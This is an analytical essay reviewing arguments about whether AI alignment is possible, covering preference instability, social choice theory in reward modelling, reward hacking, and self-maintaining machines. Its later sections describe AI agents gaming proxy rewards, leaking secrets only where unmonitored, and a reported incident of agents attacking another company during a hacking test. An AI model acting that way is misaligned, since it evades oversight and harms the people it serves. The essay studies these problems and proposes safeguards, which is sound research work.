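Some evidence suggests that AI can shift people's priorities even when nobody intends it to. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first chatted for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The others read a fixed set of considerations written by AI. Afterwards, those who had chatted gave personal interests more priority relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations.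 By the next task, which they did without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Such a brief shift is hardly a change of character, but it could affect a lasting decision, such as whether to accept a job in another city.

### Does alignment need a complete ranking?

All four claims are largely true, but they make alignment with one person impossible only if alignment needs a complete and stable ranking of everything that could happen. Defenders of alignment can either try to supply such a ranking or do without one.

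One candidate is the informed preferences on Gabriel's list, also called idealised preferences, which are what the father would want if he knew the facts and thought clearly. (Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole.) This approach deals well with plain mistakes. When Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed their preferences for real money, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they understood how they could lose money indefinitely. Two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. But the interviewer pressed reluctant students harder and harder, so some may have given in without being convinced. Working out what a person would think after ideal reflection raises the same difficulty, because the result may depend on who guides the reflection.

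Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that learning isn't the only thing that changes people's values. Someone who takes up a new way of life, or gets used to oppression, ends up with different values but not necessarily better informed ones. In such cases, ideal reflection gives no single answer about what the person values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI with the standards that suit its role rather than with anyone's preferences. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, lets people's values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. When Alice asks for fast food, it might remind her of her earlier request, ask what has changed and then do as she says, without ranking her selves. They think training on human feedback already works somewhat like this, because raters typically judge whether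 an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as manipulation, and people may disagree, but they can probably agree more easily on how a nurse should behave than on what every patient should want.

The most modest target is to avoid outcomes the person clearly rejects. No way of asking would make the father want the house to burn down, even if he prices bets strangely. Carroll and colleagues define a strict version, in which an AI may act only if every self the person could become would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Repairing the smoke alarm would probably pass this test, but converting Bob fails it. A single dissenting self can veto any action, and in Bob's case the AI may only do nothing. A looser rule could count only rejections that persist across moods, years and ways of asking.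 It would give little guidance on care homes, but it would rule out most of the disasters people worry about.

### Helping people who change their minds

Researchers should therefore focus less on recovering a person's complete ranking and more on finding the parts of it that are stable. They could ask about the same decision as a choice and as a price, ask again a week later, and let the assistant act alone only where the answers agree. Keswani and colleagues also recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices, which would help distinguish a tired participant from one who has reconsidered.

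Developers should state what they assume about human error and test how much the assistant's behavior depends on those assumptions. If one plausible assumption leads the assistant to order cigarettes and another leads it to order nicotine patches, it should ask the user before ordering either.

Limits on influence matter most when a system is rewarded for satisfying people it can change. Making the system plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. Carroll and colleagues show that this removes the incentive for slow persuasion but can also hide the long-term harm of clickbait, which attracts attention now but loses trust later. Developers could measure users' values before use, immediately afterwards and some months later, and compare them with the values of people who never used the system. For a tutor or therapy chatbot, which is meant to change people, developers could also ask users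 beforehand which changes they want.

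## Can many people's values be combined into one target?

A group's combined values can be inconsistent even if each member's values are consistent. This matters for a household assistant, and much more for a language model with millions of users, whose developers have to decide how it responds to requests that people disagree about.

### Going round in a circle

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. It could give a verdict, set out both sides or decline to discuss the matter. Three equally large groups of people rank these responses as follows:

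| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Verdict | Both sides | Decline |
| Group 2 | Both sides | Decline | Verdict |
| Group 3 | Decline | Verdict | Both sides |

Each ranking makes sense. Group 1 wants as much guidance as possible. Group 2 doesn't want machines to tell people what to think. Group 3 wants machines to stay out of ethics, but would rather have an open opinion than a slanted survey of views that passes for neutral. Yet groups 1 and 3 prefer the verdict to both sides, groups 1 and 2 prefer both sides to declining, and groups 2 and 3 prefer declining to the verdict. So whatever the chatbot does, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

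A developer who put the responses to a vote two at a time could make any of them win by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote is between giving a verdict and presenting both sides, the verdict wins but then loses to declining. If the first vote is between presenting both sides and declining, presenting both sides wins but then loses to the verdict.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It would be reasonable to want such a rule to meet five conditions:

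1. It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. The collective ranking covers all the options and never goes round in a circle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking. (Economists call this Pareto optimality.)
4. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third.
5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.

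No rule meets all five conditions. The proof can use the same three groups. A set of people is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all of them do. By condition 3, everyone together is decisive. Suppose a decisive set of two or more people is split into groups 1 and 2, everybody else is in group 3, and the groups have the rankings in the table. Groups 1 and 2 both rank presenting both sides above declining, so the collective ranking must too. If the collective ranking also puts presenting both sides above giving a verdict, it matches group 2's preference against everyone else's. If it doesn't, giving a verdict ranks at least level with presenting both sides and therefore above declining, which matches group 1's preference against everyone else's. By condition 4, the group whose preference prevailed would get its way on those two responses whatever anybody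 thought of the third. A short further argument extends this to every pair, so that group is decisive on its own. Repeating the split on each new decisive group eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

### Raters as voters

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to training on human feedback by treating the raters as voters and the model's possible responses as candidates. The theorem then covers any method that turns the raters' rankings into a single ranking. As a result, two developers with identical raters can end up with different models if they use different voting rules. In one of Mishra's examples, groups with the same pattern of rankings as those above make up 30%, 45% and 25% of the raters. Counting first choices selects the both-sides response, with 45%. Eliminating the least popular first choice and transferring its votes selects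 the verdict, with 55%. Mishra therefore wants developers to disclose their voting rules.

Mishra also concludes from a theorem by Amartya Sen that nobody can align one model with all its users in this way. Sen showed that no rule for combining preferences can work for all possible preferences, respect unanimous ones, and let at least two people each decide one purely personal matter. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, "the libertine reads it" beats "nobody reads it", which beats "the prude reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so every option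 loses to another.

Mishra's version, about two raters and three statements on a political party, uses slightly different rankings from Sen's and doesn't produce a conflict. Sen's version does, but only because each man cares what the other reads. A chatbot could let each user decide what he reads, whatever his neighbours would prefer. That would violate the unanimity condition, but few people would call the chatbot misaligned for that.

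### When training overrules everybody

In practice, developers don't hold votes. They fit a reward model to the raters' comparisons, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, asked which of the conditions on voting rules this method meets. They studied linear reward models, which describe each response by a few numbers and score it by a weighted sum of them. The standard method chooses the weights that minimise

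loss = the sum, over all comparisons, of ln(1 + e^(score of rejected response − score of chosen response))

Ge and colleagues proved that the resulting model can give the lower score to a response that every rater prefers. It can also contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some choice of weights would reproduce that ranking. Models trained with a broad family of similar loss functions can fail in the same two ways.

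Training can overrule a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how with a simple case. A single rater values each unit of clarity at half a point and each unit of honesty at one point. Response A is one unit clearer than B and equally honest. Response C is 0.01 units less clear than B but 0.01 units more honest, so the rater prefers A to C and C to B. If the weights can't exceed a fixed overall size, training puts nearly all the weight on clarity, because this makes A score much higher than the other response in two of the three comparisons. B then scores higher than C, although the only rater prefers C. Disagreement among several raters can limit the weights in a similar way, because training penalizes a large difference in scores whenever some raters chose the lower-scoring response.

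Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks, can fail in the same way. They also show that linear models respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly and the responses in each pair are equally far apart. This setting is idealised, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which responses to compare.

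These results show that the standard method is flawed, not that aggregation is impossible. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both conditions the standard method fails. It ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes, as far as a linear model can express that order, and never overrules a unanimous preference. The rule doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because its order for two responses can depend on how they compare with other responses. The proofs also don't show how often real reward models rank one response above another that everyone prefers.

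### Must a model please every group?

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They call a model universally aligned only if every group accepts every response it might give, and they don't count refusing to answer as a solution. They argue that no model can meet this standard if groups have real moral disagreements.

However, they define disagreement as one group accepting some response that another rejects, which isn't enough to prove the conclusion. If group 1 would accept either a verdict or both sides of the issue, and group 2 would accept only a response that gives both sides, the chatbot can satisfy both groups by giving both sides. The proof requires a case where no response is acceptable to every group, and the conclusion then follows immediately from the definition.

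Habib and colleagues also argue that trying to be fair to every group can fail them all. Suppose each of N groups gives its favourite response a score of 1 and every other response a low score ε, and is satisfied if the average score is at least τ. A model that gives the N favourites equally often earns an average score from each group of

ε + (1 − ε)/N

If ε is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, two groups would both be satisfied, with an average of 0.55, but three would all be dissatisfied, with 0.4. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that there is no compromise that every group would score at 0.6. And a model that always gave one group's favourite would satisfy that group, so the failure comes from mixing the favourites as well as from the disagreement. (In the strictest case, the paper cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as the reason for giving them equally often, but that theorem is about whether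 voters can gain by misreporting their preferences.)

### A puzzle about populations

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, but sees a deeper problem in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. Hospital systems that allocate money and doctors' time already face such comparisons, because they trade off people's length of life, quality of life and fertility.

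The simplest of the theorems that Eckersley discusses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Suppose a million people all have a welfare of 100, where anything above 0 is a life worth living. Four claims about this population seem plausible:

1. Raising everyone to 101 and adding a large number of people at 1 doesn't make things worse, because the original people gain and the new lives are worth living.
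2. If the added group is large enough, putting everyone at 2 instead would be at least as good, because it removes the inequality and nearly everybody gains.
3. Putting everyone at 3 would be better still, because everyone gains and they remain equal.
4. The original million are at least as good as any population at 3, however large, because no number of barely worthwhile lives outweighs theirs. (If a million very happy people are not enough for this, the argument can start with more.)

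The first three claims imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the original million, which contradicts the fourth. So no complete ranking of populations fits all four.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives. One option is for a system to leave some comparisons open. When four claims rank outcomes in a circle, it must leave at least two comparisons open, because accepting any three of the claims would settle the fourth comparison. Another option is to assign each claim a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four claims, so their probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of n claims, at least one must be 1/n or more.

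Eckersley has another reason for wanting uncertainty. He conjectures that a powerful system certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others who might get in its way, while an uncertain one will do so only if they threaten a wide range of objectives. This is plausible, since someone who may be wrong has a reason to keep people around who can object, but the theorem doesn't support it.

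It also matters how an uncertain system decides what to do. If it gives each outcome a value under each moral theory and picks the highest average, its choices follow a single complete ranking, and the theorem applies to that ranking. If it always picks whichever of two outcomes is more likely to be better, its choices can form a cycle, as they do when it gives a one-third probability to each of the rankings in the table above. Asking a person for help avoids both problems, but the person then faces the same four claims. A philosopher could also reject one of the claims, as defenders of very large populations reject the fourth. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a rejection into a machine while people disagree so much. This is a good reason for caution in decisions about who will exist, but it has little bearing on how a chatbot answers questions about meat.

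### Ways round Arrow's theorem

Elections work tolerably well despite Arrow's theorem. Most voting rules give up condition 4. The Borda count, for example, awards two points for a first choice among three options and one for a second. With Mishra's percentages, 100 raters would give 120 points to presenting both sides, 95 to declining and 85 to the verdict. But if declining were not an option, the verdict would beat presenting both sides by 55 votes to 45. A third response can therefore reverse the order of the other two, which is odd but not a disaster. According to a result that Ge and colleagues cite, the standard method of training on feedback ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does if the reward model can give each response any score.

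Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Suppose people could also report how strongly they feel, by scoring each option out of ten. If group 1 gives the verdict 10, presenting both sides 9 and declining 0, group 2 gives them 0, 10 and 6, and group 3 gives them 3, 2 and 10, then presenting both sides wins with 21 points. But adding up scores requires one person's 10 to mean the same as another's, and people who want to win have a reason to exaggerate.

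Condition 1 may be unnecessarily strict, since a rule only has to work for the disagreements people really have. Majority voting can't produce a cycle if the options lie on a line and, on each side of their favourite, everyone prefers closer options to more distant ones. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. A dispute about how much detail a chatbot should give probably fits this pattern. The dispute about meat doesn't fit if the options are ordered as giving a verdict, presenting both sides and declining, because group 3 prefers both ends to the middle.

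Developers can also stop looking for a single collective ranking. Mishra recommends models aligned with particular groups of users, and a chatbot could ask each user whether they want a verdict. This works easily for tone, advice and religious observance, but it fails when one person's model affects somebody else. A driver may want a car that never gives way, but that would endanger pedestrians, and letting a terrorist choose a model that helps build weapons would be absurd.

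When people have to share one outcome, the developer could draw one rater at random and follow that person's ranking. This method respects unanimous preferences, never ranks options in a circle, and gives every rater the same chance of being chosen, but the same set of rankings can produce different results. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, drawing on the philosopher John Broome, makes a moral case for randomness in algorithmic decisions, on the grounds that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A lottery might be a fair way to share out a scarce medicine, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether a model may help to start a war.

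The key premise of the impossibility argument is therefore that one system must serve everyone using one fair ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also dispute the broader premise that aligning AI with many people means aggregating their preferences. But some decisions still have to be the same for everyone, and someone has to decide which ones.

### A fair process instead of a fair ranking

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop Gabriel's earlier call for fair principles in *A Matter of Principle?*, where they propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. They object that the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and doesn't address the need to justify a system to the people it affects. A vegetarian and a butcher won't agree on what a chatbot should say about meat, but they might both accept a principle for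 answering moral questions if they had a fair say in choosing it.

One such process is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. Someone who didn't know whether they were a butcher or a vegetarian would have no reason to favour either. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* adds that the public can understand and assess principles more easily than a huge dataset of individual choices.

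Critics reply that this doesn't settle the dispute. As Großmann puts it, the problem becomes defining a fair process instead of finding the right values. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a similar case against relying on any social aggregation, because somebody has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and these are all moral choices. For example, somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's principles should reflect the views of its users, of everyone it affects, or also the interests of animals.

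Their main example shows how much the result can depend on the method used to combine values. A moderation system has to decide whether to remove a post with the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Removing the post protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect the child's dignity. If an action needs at least two considerations in its favour, the system is only permitted to leave the post up. If a single consideration against an action rules it out, neither option is permitted. People who agree about every relevant fact and value could therefore still get different results by using different rules.

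The critics are right that no process is morally neutral. If every process had to come from an earlier fair process, the chain would never end. But people often accept a process without proof that it is fair, and they accept results they dislike, as most losing voters do after an election. They also often find it easier to agree that some processes are unfair, such as letting a company choose the principles in secret. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who thinks a fair process avoids moral argument, but much weaker against Gabriel and Keeling's claim that AI has to be justifiable to the people it affects.

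Current methods may not meet that standard. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles. According to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary by their research group, MINT, they found that none of these methods makes morally controversial outputs politically legitimate enough, or provides enough reason to think the outputs are correct.

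### Keeping disagreement visible

Averaging over raters keeps developers from seeing where people disagree. Habib and colleagues recommend letting raters mark several responses as acceptable, veto some, or say that two are not comparable, instead of making them pick a winner every time. If all three groups in the meat example found one of the responses acceptable, this data would show it, whereas forced choices would show only the circle. Researchers could measure how common such circles are by asking the same raters to rank three or more responses to each of several thousand contested requests.

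Developers could also search for pairs of responses where the raters all agree but the reward model disagrees with them, and collect more comparisons like those. For the remaining disputes, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to get there. An average approval rate of 80% could mean that everyone dislikes a fifth of the answers or that a fifth of people dislike all of them, so developers should publish results for each group.

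Legitimacy is harder to measure, but researchers should ask the people whose views lost. They could have several groups each choose a chatbot's principles by a different process, show each participant an answer they disagree with, and ask whether they accept the chatbot's right to give it. The researchers should ask again after a few months, when participants have seen whose views usually win.

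## Can training on limited feedback produce an aligned system?

Even if everyone accepted a target, and a panel of people could always tell whether an assistant had met it, developers would still have to train a neural network to meet it using a finite number of examples and scores. Critics argue that the scores will be slightly wrong and will miss the cases that matter most. They also argue that a system trained on scores will learn to behave well only where somebody is checking, and that even a tiny remaining failure rate is too high.

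### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. For example, a low acceptance rate is a reasonable sign of a good university as long as nobody is trying to lower it, but some universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. Optimisation selects whatever scores highest, including strange behaviour for which the measure no longer tracks the goal. In AI this leads to reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measured objective while failing the intended one, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

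In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a measure is safe to optimise. They compare a true reward, which scores policies by what people want, with a proxy reward used to train the system. The pair is "hackable" if the proxy scores one policy higher than another and the true reward ranks the two the other way round.

Suppose a family wants its assistant to clean the kitchen and test the smoke alarm every day, and cares about both equally. If c is the fraction of days on which it cleans and a is the fraction on which it tests the alarm, then

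true reward = c + a

Alarm tests are hard to verify, so the developers reward only cleaning, which makes the proxy c. If the assistant has to do each job either always or never, it has four possible policies, and the proxy never scores the worse of two policies higher. But suppose the assistant can also do a job on only some days. Cleaning on nine days out of ten and never testing the alarm scores 0.9 on both the true reward and the proxy. Testing the alarm every day and never cleaning has a true reward of 1 but scores 0 on the proxy, so the proxy scores the worse policy higher.

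Adding alarm testing to the proxy with nearly the right weight doesn't solve this. Under the proxy c + 0.9a, an assistant that always tests the alarm and never cleans scores 0.9, and its true reward is 1. If it instead cleans on 95% of days and never tests the alarm, its proxy score rises to 0.95 but its true reward falls to 0.95. Only a proxy that weights the two jobs equally avoids all such reversals.

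Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Both rewards depend linearly on how often the system takes each action in each situation, so in all other cases some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help. But if there is only a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

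The theorem shows that a harmful trade exists, but not how much harm it does. When the proxy c + 0.9a rises, the true reward can fall by at most 0.1, out of a maximum of 2. When the proxy c rises, the true reward can fall by almost 1. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Optimising a slightly wrong proxy may well not count as reward hacking under this definition.

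How hard developers optimise also matters. In several experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They conclude that developers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Developers don't have to maximise an imperfect measure without limit, so the argument from Goodhart's law doesn't rule out alignment.

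### Many values and rare situations

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much feedback alignment needs in the first place. In this model, N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. They start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' estimates very probably differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, even perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power need

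number of bits ≥ k × M × N² × log₂(1/ε)

where k is a fixed positive number. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and having ten times as many agents multiplies it by a hundred. Greater precision is cheap by comparison, since halving ε only adds one to the logarithm.

Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable follows from the bound only if there are an enormous number of values. If k is 1, then ten objectives, a thousand agents and a tolerance of 0.01 require about 66 million bits, or eight megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. The minimum becomes unmanageable if, for example, almost every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Someone who thinks that human values follow from a modest number of principles can accept the theorem without accepting that encoding those values is intractable.

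*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves the worst-case bound using agents who must agree on a sum of numbers that each of them knows privately. This case is unusual, because people who grew up in the same world, and models trained on what they wrote, have much more in common than those agents do.

The number of possible situations is a more serious problem. Suppose a gas leak happens on one night in a million. A random sample of 1,000 nights then has a 0.1% chance of including a leak, so an assistant that would handle a leak badly will almost certainly score as well as one that would handle it properly. More generally, Nayebi proves that if agents learn each other's views by sampling, and their beliefs differ only about some very rare state, the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with the number of possible states.

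From this, Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". That is too strong, because a system may still do the right thing in a situation its training never covered. Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power could need more steps to agree than there are atoms in the universe, but this figure is an upper limit for one method, and another method might need far fewer.

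Nayebi is right, though, that developers should concentrate oversight on the cases that matter most for safety instead of trying to cover everything evenly. They can simulate rare disasters, but only the ones that somebody thinks of. For example, a gas leak might happen on one night in a million, but developers can simulate a thousand of them in an afternoon.

### Can examples teach a rule that nobody can write down?

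Yao thinks safe machine learning is a contradiction because it requires people to foresee such cases. In what Yao calls the enumeration paradox, people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for behaving well, but to teach a machine a rule safely, they need examples from every context where the rule applies. They could produce those examples only if they already knew what the rule required in every context, which is what they couldn't list in the first place.

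The argument depends on the premise that the examples have to cover every context, but networks can generalise beyond their examples. Networks trained on some sums, for instance, get new ones right. People can also judge cases they would never have thought to list. A parent may never have imagined an assistant drying the cat in the oven, but would know at once that it shouldn't. Developers can therefore run a system in a simulation and ask people to judge its unexpected behaviour. Yao's stated conclusion is that "perfect" safety is impossible, and a network that generalises well may still generalise wrongly somewhere. But this is a much weaker claim than saying that training can't produce an aligned system.

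A more basic problem with Yao's claim that safe policies have measure zero is that its proof fails. Yao defines a network's safety margin as the smallest distance between any input it could receive and the point where its behaviour becomes unsafe, and counts the network as safe if this margin is at least ε. Yao then argues that some tiny change to any safe network's parameters would push the margin below ε, so the set of safe networks has no volume. But this is true only of networks whose margin is exactly ε. If ε is 1 and a network has a margin of 3, a tiny change might reduce it to 2.99. Yao also states in the proof that the margin varies continuously with the parameters, which implies that any network with a margin above ε is surrounded by a region of other safe networks.

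Yao's own experiment also contradicts the theorem. Of 50,000 random policies, 0.372% met the safety threshold of less than a 1% probability of causing harm, so even random sampling would find a safe policy about once in 270 attempts. If safe policies had measure zero, as the theorem claims, the sample should have contained none, but Yao takes the result as support for the theorem.

Another of Yao's theorems puts the fraction of safe policies at one in 65,536 for a system with four yes-or-no inputs. These inputs make 16 possible situations, and a policy answers yes or no in each, so there are 65,536 possible policies. The theorem assumes that only one of them is safe. If only one of the 16 situations were dangerous, half of the policies would be safe.

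Even if safe policies were extremely rare, training could still find them, because it doesn't choose policies at random. Almost no random setting of a language model's parameters produces grammatical English, yet training reliably finds settings that do. Yao replies that training for ability pushes a system away from safety, because ability depends on broad patterns and safety on arbitrary exceptions. Yao only sketches this argument, and it applies at most to developers who reward ability alone.

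### Behaving well only where somebody checks

A better argument is that training pushes in the wrong direction. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) compare AI systems to drivers who slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it. A driver in enough of a hurry may decide to break the limit and pay the fine. They argue that rewards can teach rules only in this way, as penalties to be weighed against the benefits of breaking them.

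Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that negotiates deals by email and must never reveal what is in its owner's private messages. Someone who respects this rule doesn't treat closing a deal as a reason to break it, although they might break it to prevent serious harm. Training, however, can only subtract points for revealing a secret, and a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty. The penalty also applies only when a reviewer or an automatic monitor notices the leak. The researchers therefore compare an unconditional agent, which always keeps secrets, with a conditional one, which keeps them only where it would be caught revealing them.

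| Situation | Unconditional agent | Conditional agent | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers would notice a leak | Keeps the secret | Keeps the secret | None |
| Developers score the deal, but checkers would miss a leak | Keeps the secret and loses the deal | Leaks the secret and closes the deal | Rewards the conditional agent |
| Nobody scores the deal | Keeps the secret | Leaks it if that pays | None |

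The unconditional agent has no advantage anywhere in the table. The conditional agent's advantage depends on what Baum and colleagues call goal pressure, which is how strongly training rewards finishing a task compared with stopping or asking for help. If a closed deal earns one point, and one deal in a hundred can be closed only by an unnoticed leak, the conditional agent earns an average of 0.01 points more per deal. Baum and colleagues see goal pressure in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked another company while taking a test of hacking ability. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

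This shows which agent would score higher, but not which one training will produce. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a system sometimes tries. If the email agent already tends to keep secrets because of its earlier training, and never tries leaking one, it never earns the extra points, so training can't reinforce leaking. A system trained with rewards also doesn't have to weigh those rewards afterwards. Parents catch only some of their children's lies, yet many children grow into adults who tell the truth without first calculating their chances of being caught.

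Baum and colleagues concede that something like a real constraint might emerge inside a network, and that their argument gives the direction of the pressure but not its size. They also accept that training on demonstrations, or on documents explaining the rules, doesn't penalize breaking them. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) suggests that the result depends on a system's existing goals. It predicts that a standard model trained to follow a company's policy while monitored will also follow it when unmonitored, but that a model whose own goal conflicts with the policy will tend not to.

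Baum and colleagues are still right that we can't tell from good scores what an agent does where nobody checks. Developers can also reduce the pressure that Baum and colleagues describe. If an agent earned the same point for honestly reporting that a deal is impossible as for closing it, the conditional agent would lose its advantage, although agents might then give up on deals they could have closed. Random audits would help too. If audits caught a tenth of the leaks that checkers now miss, and the penalty for each one caught were 20 points, an agent would gain one point from such a leak but lose two on average.

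However, an agent in use may be offered a deal worth far more than any it saw in training. For the few rules that no gain should outweigh, Baum and colleagues therefore recommend making violations impossible. An agent can't leak a file it has no access to, and a fixed program can hold any email to an unapproved address until a person allows it. Violations are harder to prevent when an agent could hint at a secret in an otherwise legitimate message, because recognising the hint takes judgement.

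### Is near-perfect good enough?

Suppose training succeeds almost completely, and the system fails only once in a million uses. Großmann's point that rare failures add up still applies. If each use has a probability p of failing and the uses are independent, then over n uses

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in a hundred million. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would fail catastrophically about every 11.6 days.

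The arithmetic is right, but the argument also needs the premise that near-perfect is not good enough, and that depends on what a failure does. Yao's calculation treats every error as a catastrophe. If the assistant orders the wrong milk once in a million deliveries, nobody needs it to be more reliable. Even fatal failures don't always make a technology unacceptable. As Yao notes, commercial aviation became very safe because people learned from a century of fatal crashes. After a crash, investigators can still find the fault and fix it in other planes. A failure is catastrophic here if it leaves nobody able to stop the system and repair the damage, and human extinction is the clearest case.

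What matters most is therefore the rate of failures that nobody can recover from. If other safeguards contain 999 out of every 1,000 failures, a million uses of the one-in-a-million system carry about a 0.1% chance of an uncontained failure. The risk also depends on what the system can do. A chatbot could write a billion recipes without a chance to cause an irreversible disaster, while a system that runs a laboratory full of dangerous viruses might have that chance every day.

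The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. Suppose a million homes have identical assistants, each of which fails on one day in a million. If they fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails on a given day, but more than a handful almost never do. If they share a flaw that a single event triggers, they might all work perfectly for thousands of years and then all fail on the same day. The average is one failure a day in both cases, but a town can cope with one broken assistant much more easily than with a million at once. Großmann adds that a system able to copy itself could spread a single failure to many others.

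The argument from scale is therefore weak when failures are separate and reversible, but strong when a single failure, or one flaw shared by many copies, could do irreversible damage.

### Training for emergencies and stopping in time

Developers should spend more of their limited feedback on rare, severe cases. They could simulate gas leaks, fires and break-ins far more often than they happen, and count mistakes in them more heavily. They should also keep some kinds of emergency out of training and test the system on those. If Yao is right about examples, the system should do badly on these tests. If it does well, developers have some evidence that it has learned more than a list of examples.

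To avoid over-optimising a proxy, developers need a second, more careful measure that they don't train on, such as a thorough inspection of a few homes. They should stop training when the proxy keeps improving but the inspection results don't. They can't use the inspections too often, because repeatedly picking the version that does best on them will start to over-optimise the inspections as well. Baum and colleagues also want companies to publish how often their agents stop and hand a decision back to a person.

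Developers also need to test how well people recover from failures. They could deliberately cause harmless faults in some assistants and measure how long people take to notice, whether they manage to stop the assistant, and how much of the fault's effects they can undo. Releasing each update to a few homes at a time would also help, because a shared flaw would show up while most families still had a working version.

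## Would AI systems that maintain themselves drift from the goals they were given?

Testing an update in a few homes helps only while people decide which updates spread. Suppose instead that machines like the family's assistant wrote their own updates and ran the mines and factories that made their spare parts. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, argues that such machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even if they all started out aligned.

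### What machines need

Remmelt Ellen presents Landry's argument in *The convergent dynamic we missed* and calls it "substrate-needs convergence", a substrate being the material that something is made of. It has six main premises:

1. Parts wear out, so machines that maintain themselves have to keep making new ones. (Physical)
2. Making and running hardware takes conditions that people couldn't survive, such as the temperatures and chemicals used to produce chips. (Physical)
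3. Machines that keep learning and replacing their parts will have some effects that nobody foresaw, however intelligent the machines are. (Limits of control)
4. Variants whose effects happen to help them last or multiply become more common. (Evolutionary)
5. Machines have a competitive advantage over living things. (Evolutionary)
6. No control system can detect and correct enough of these effects to stop the process. (Limits of control)

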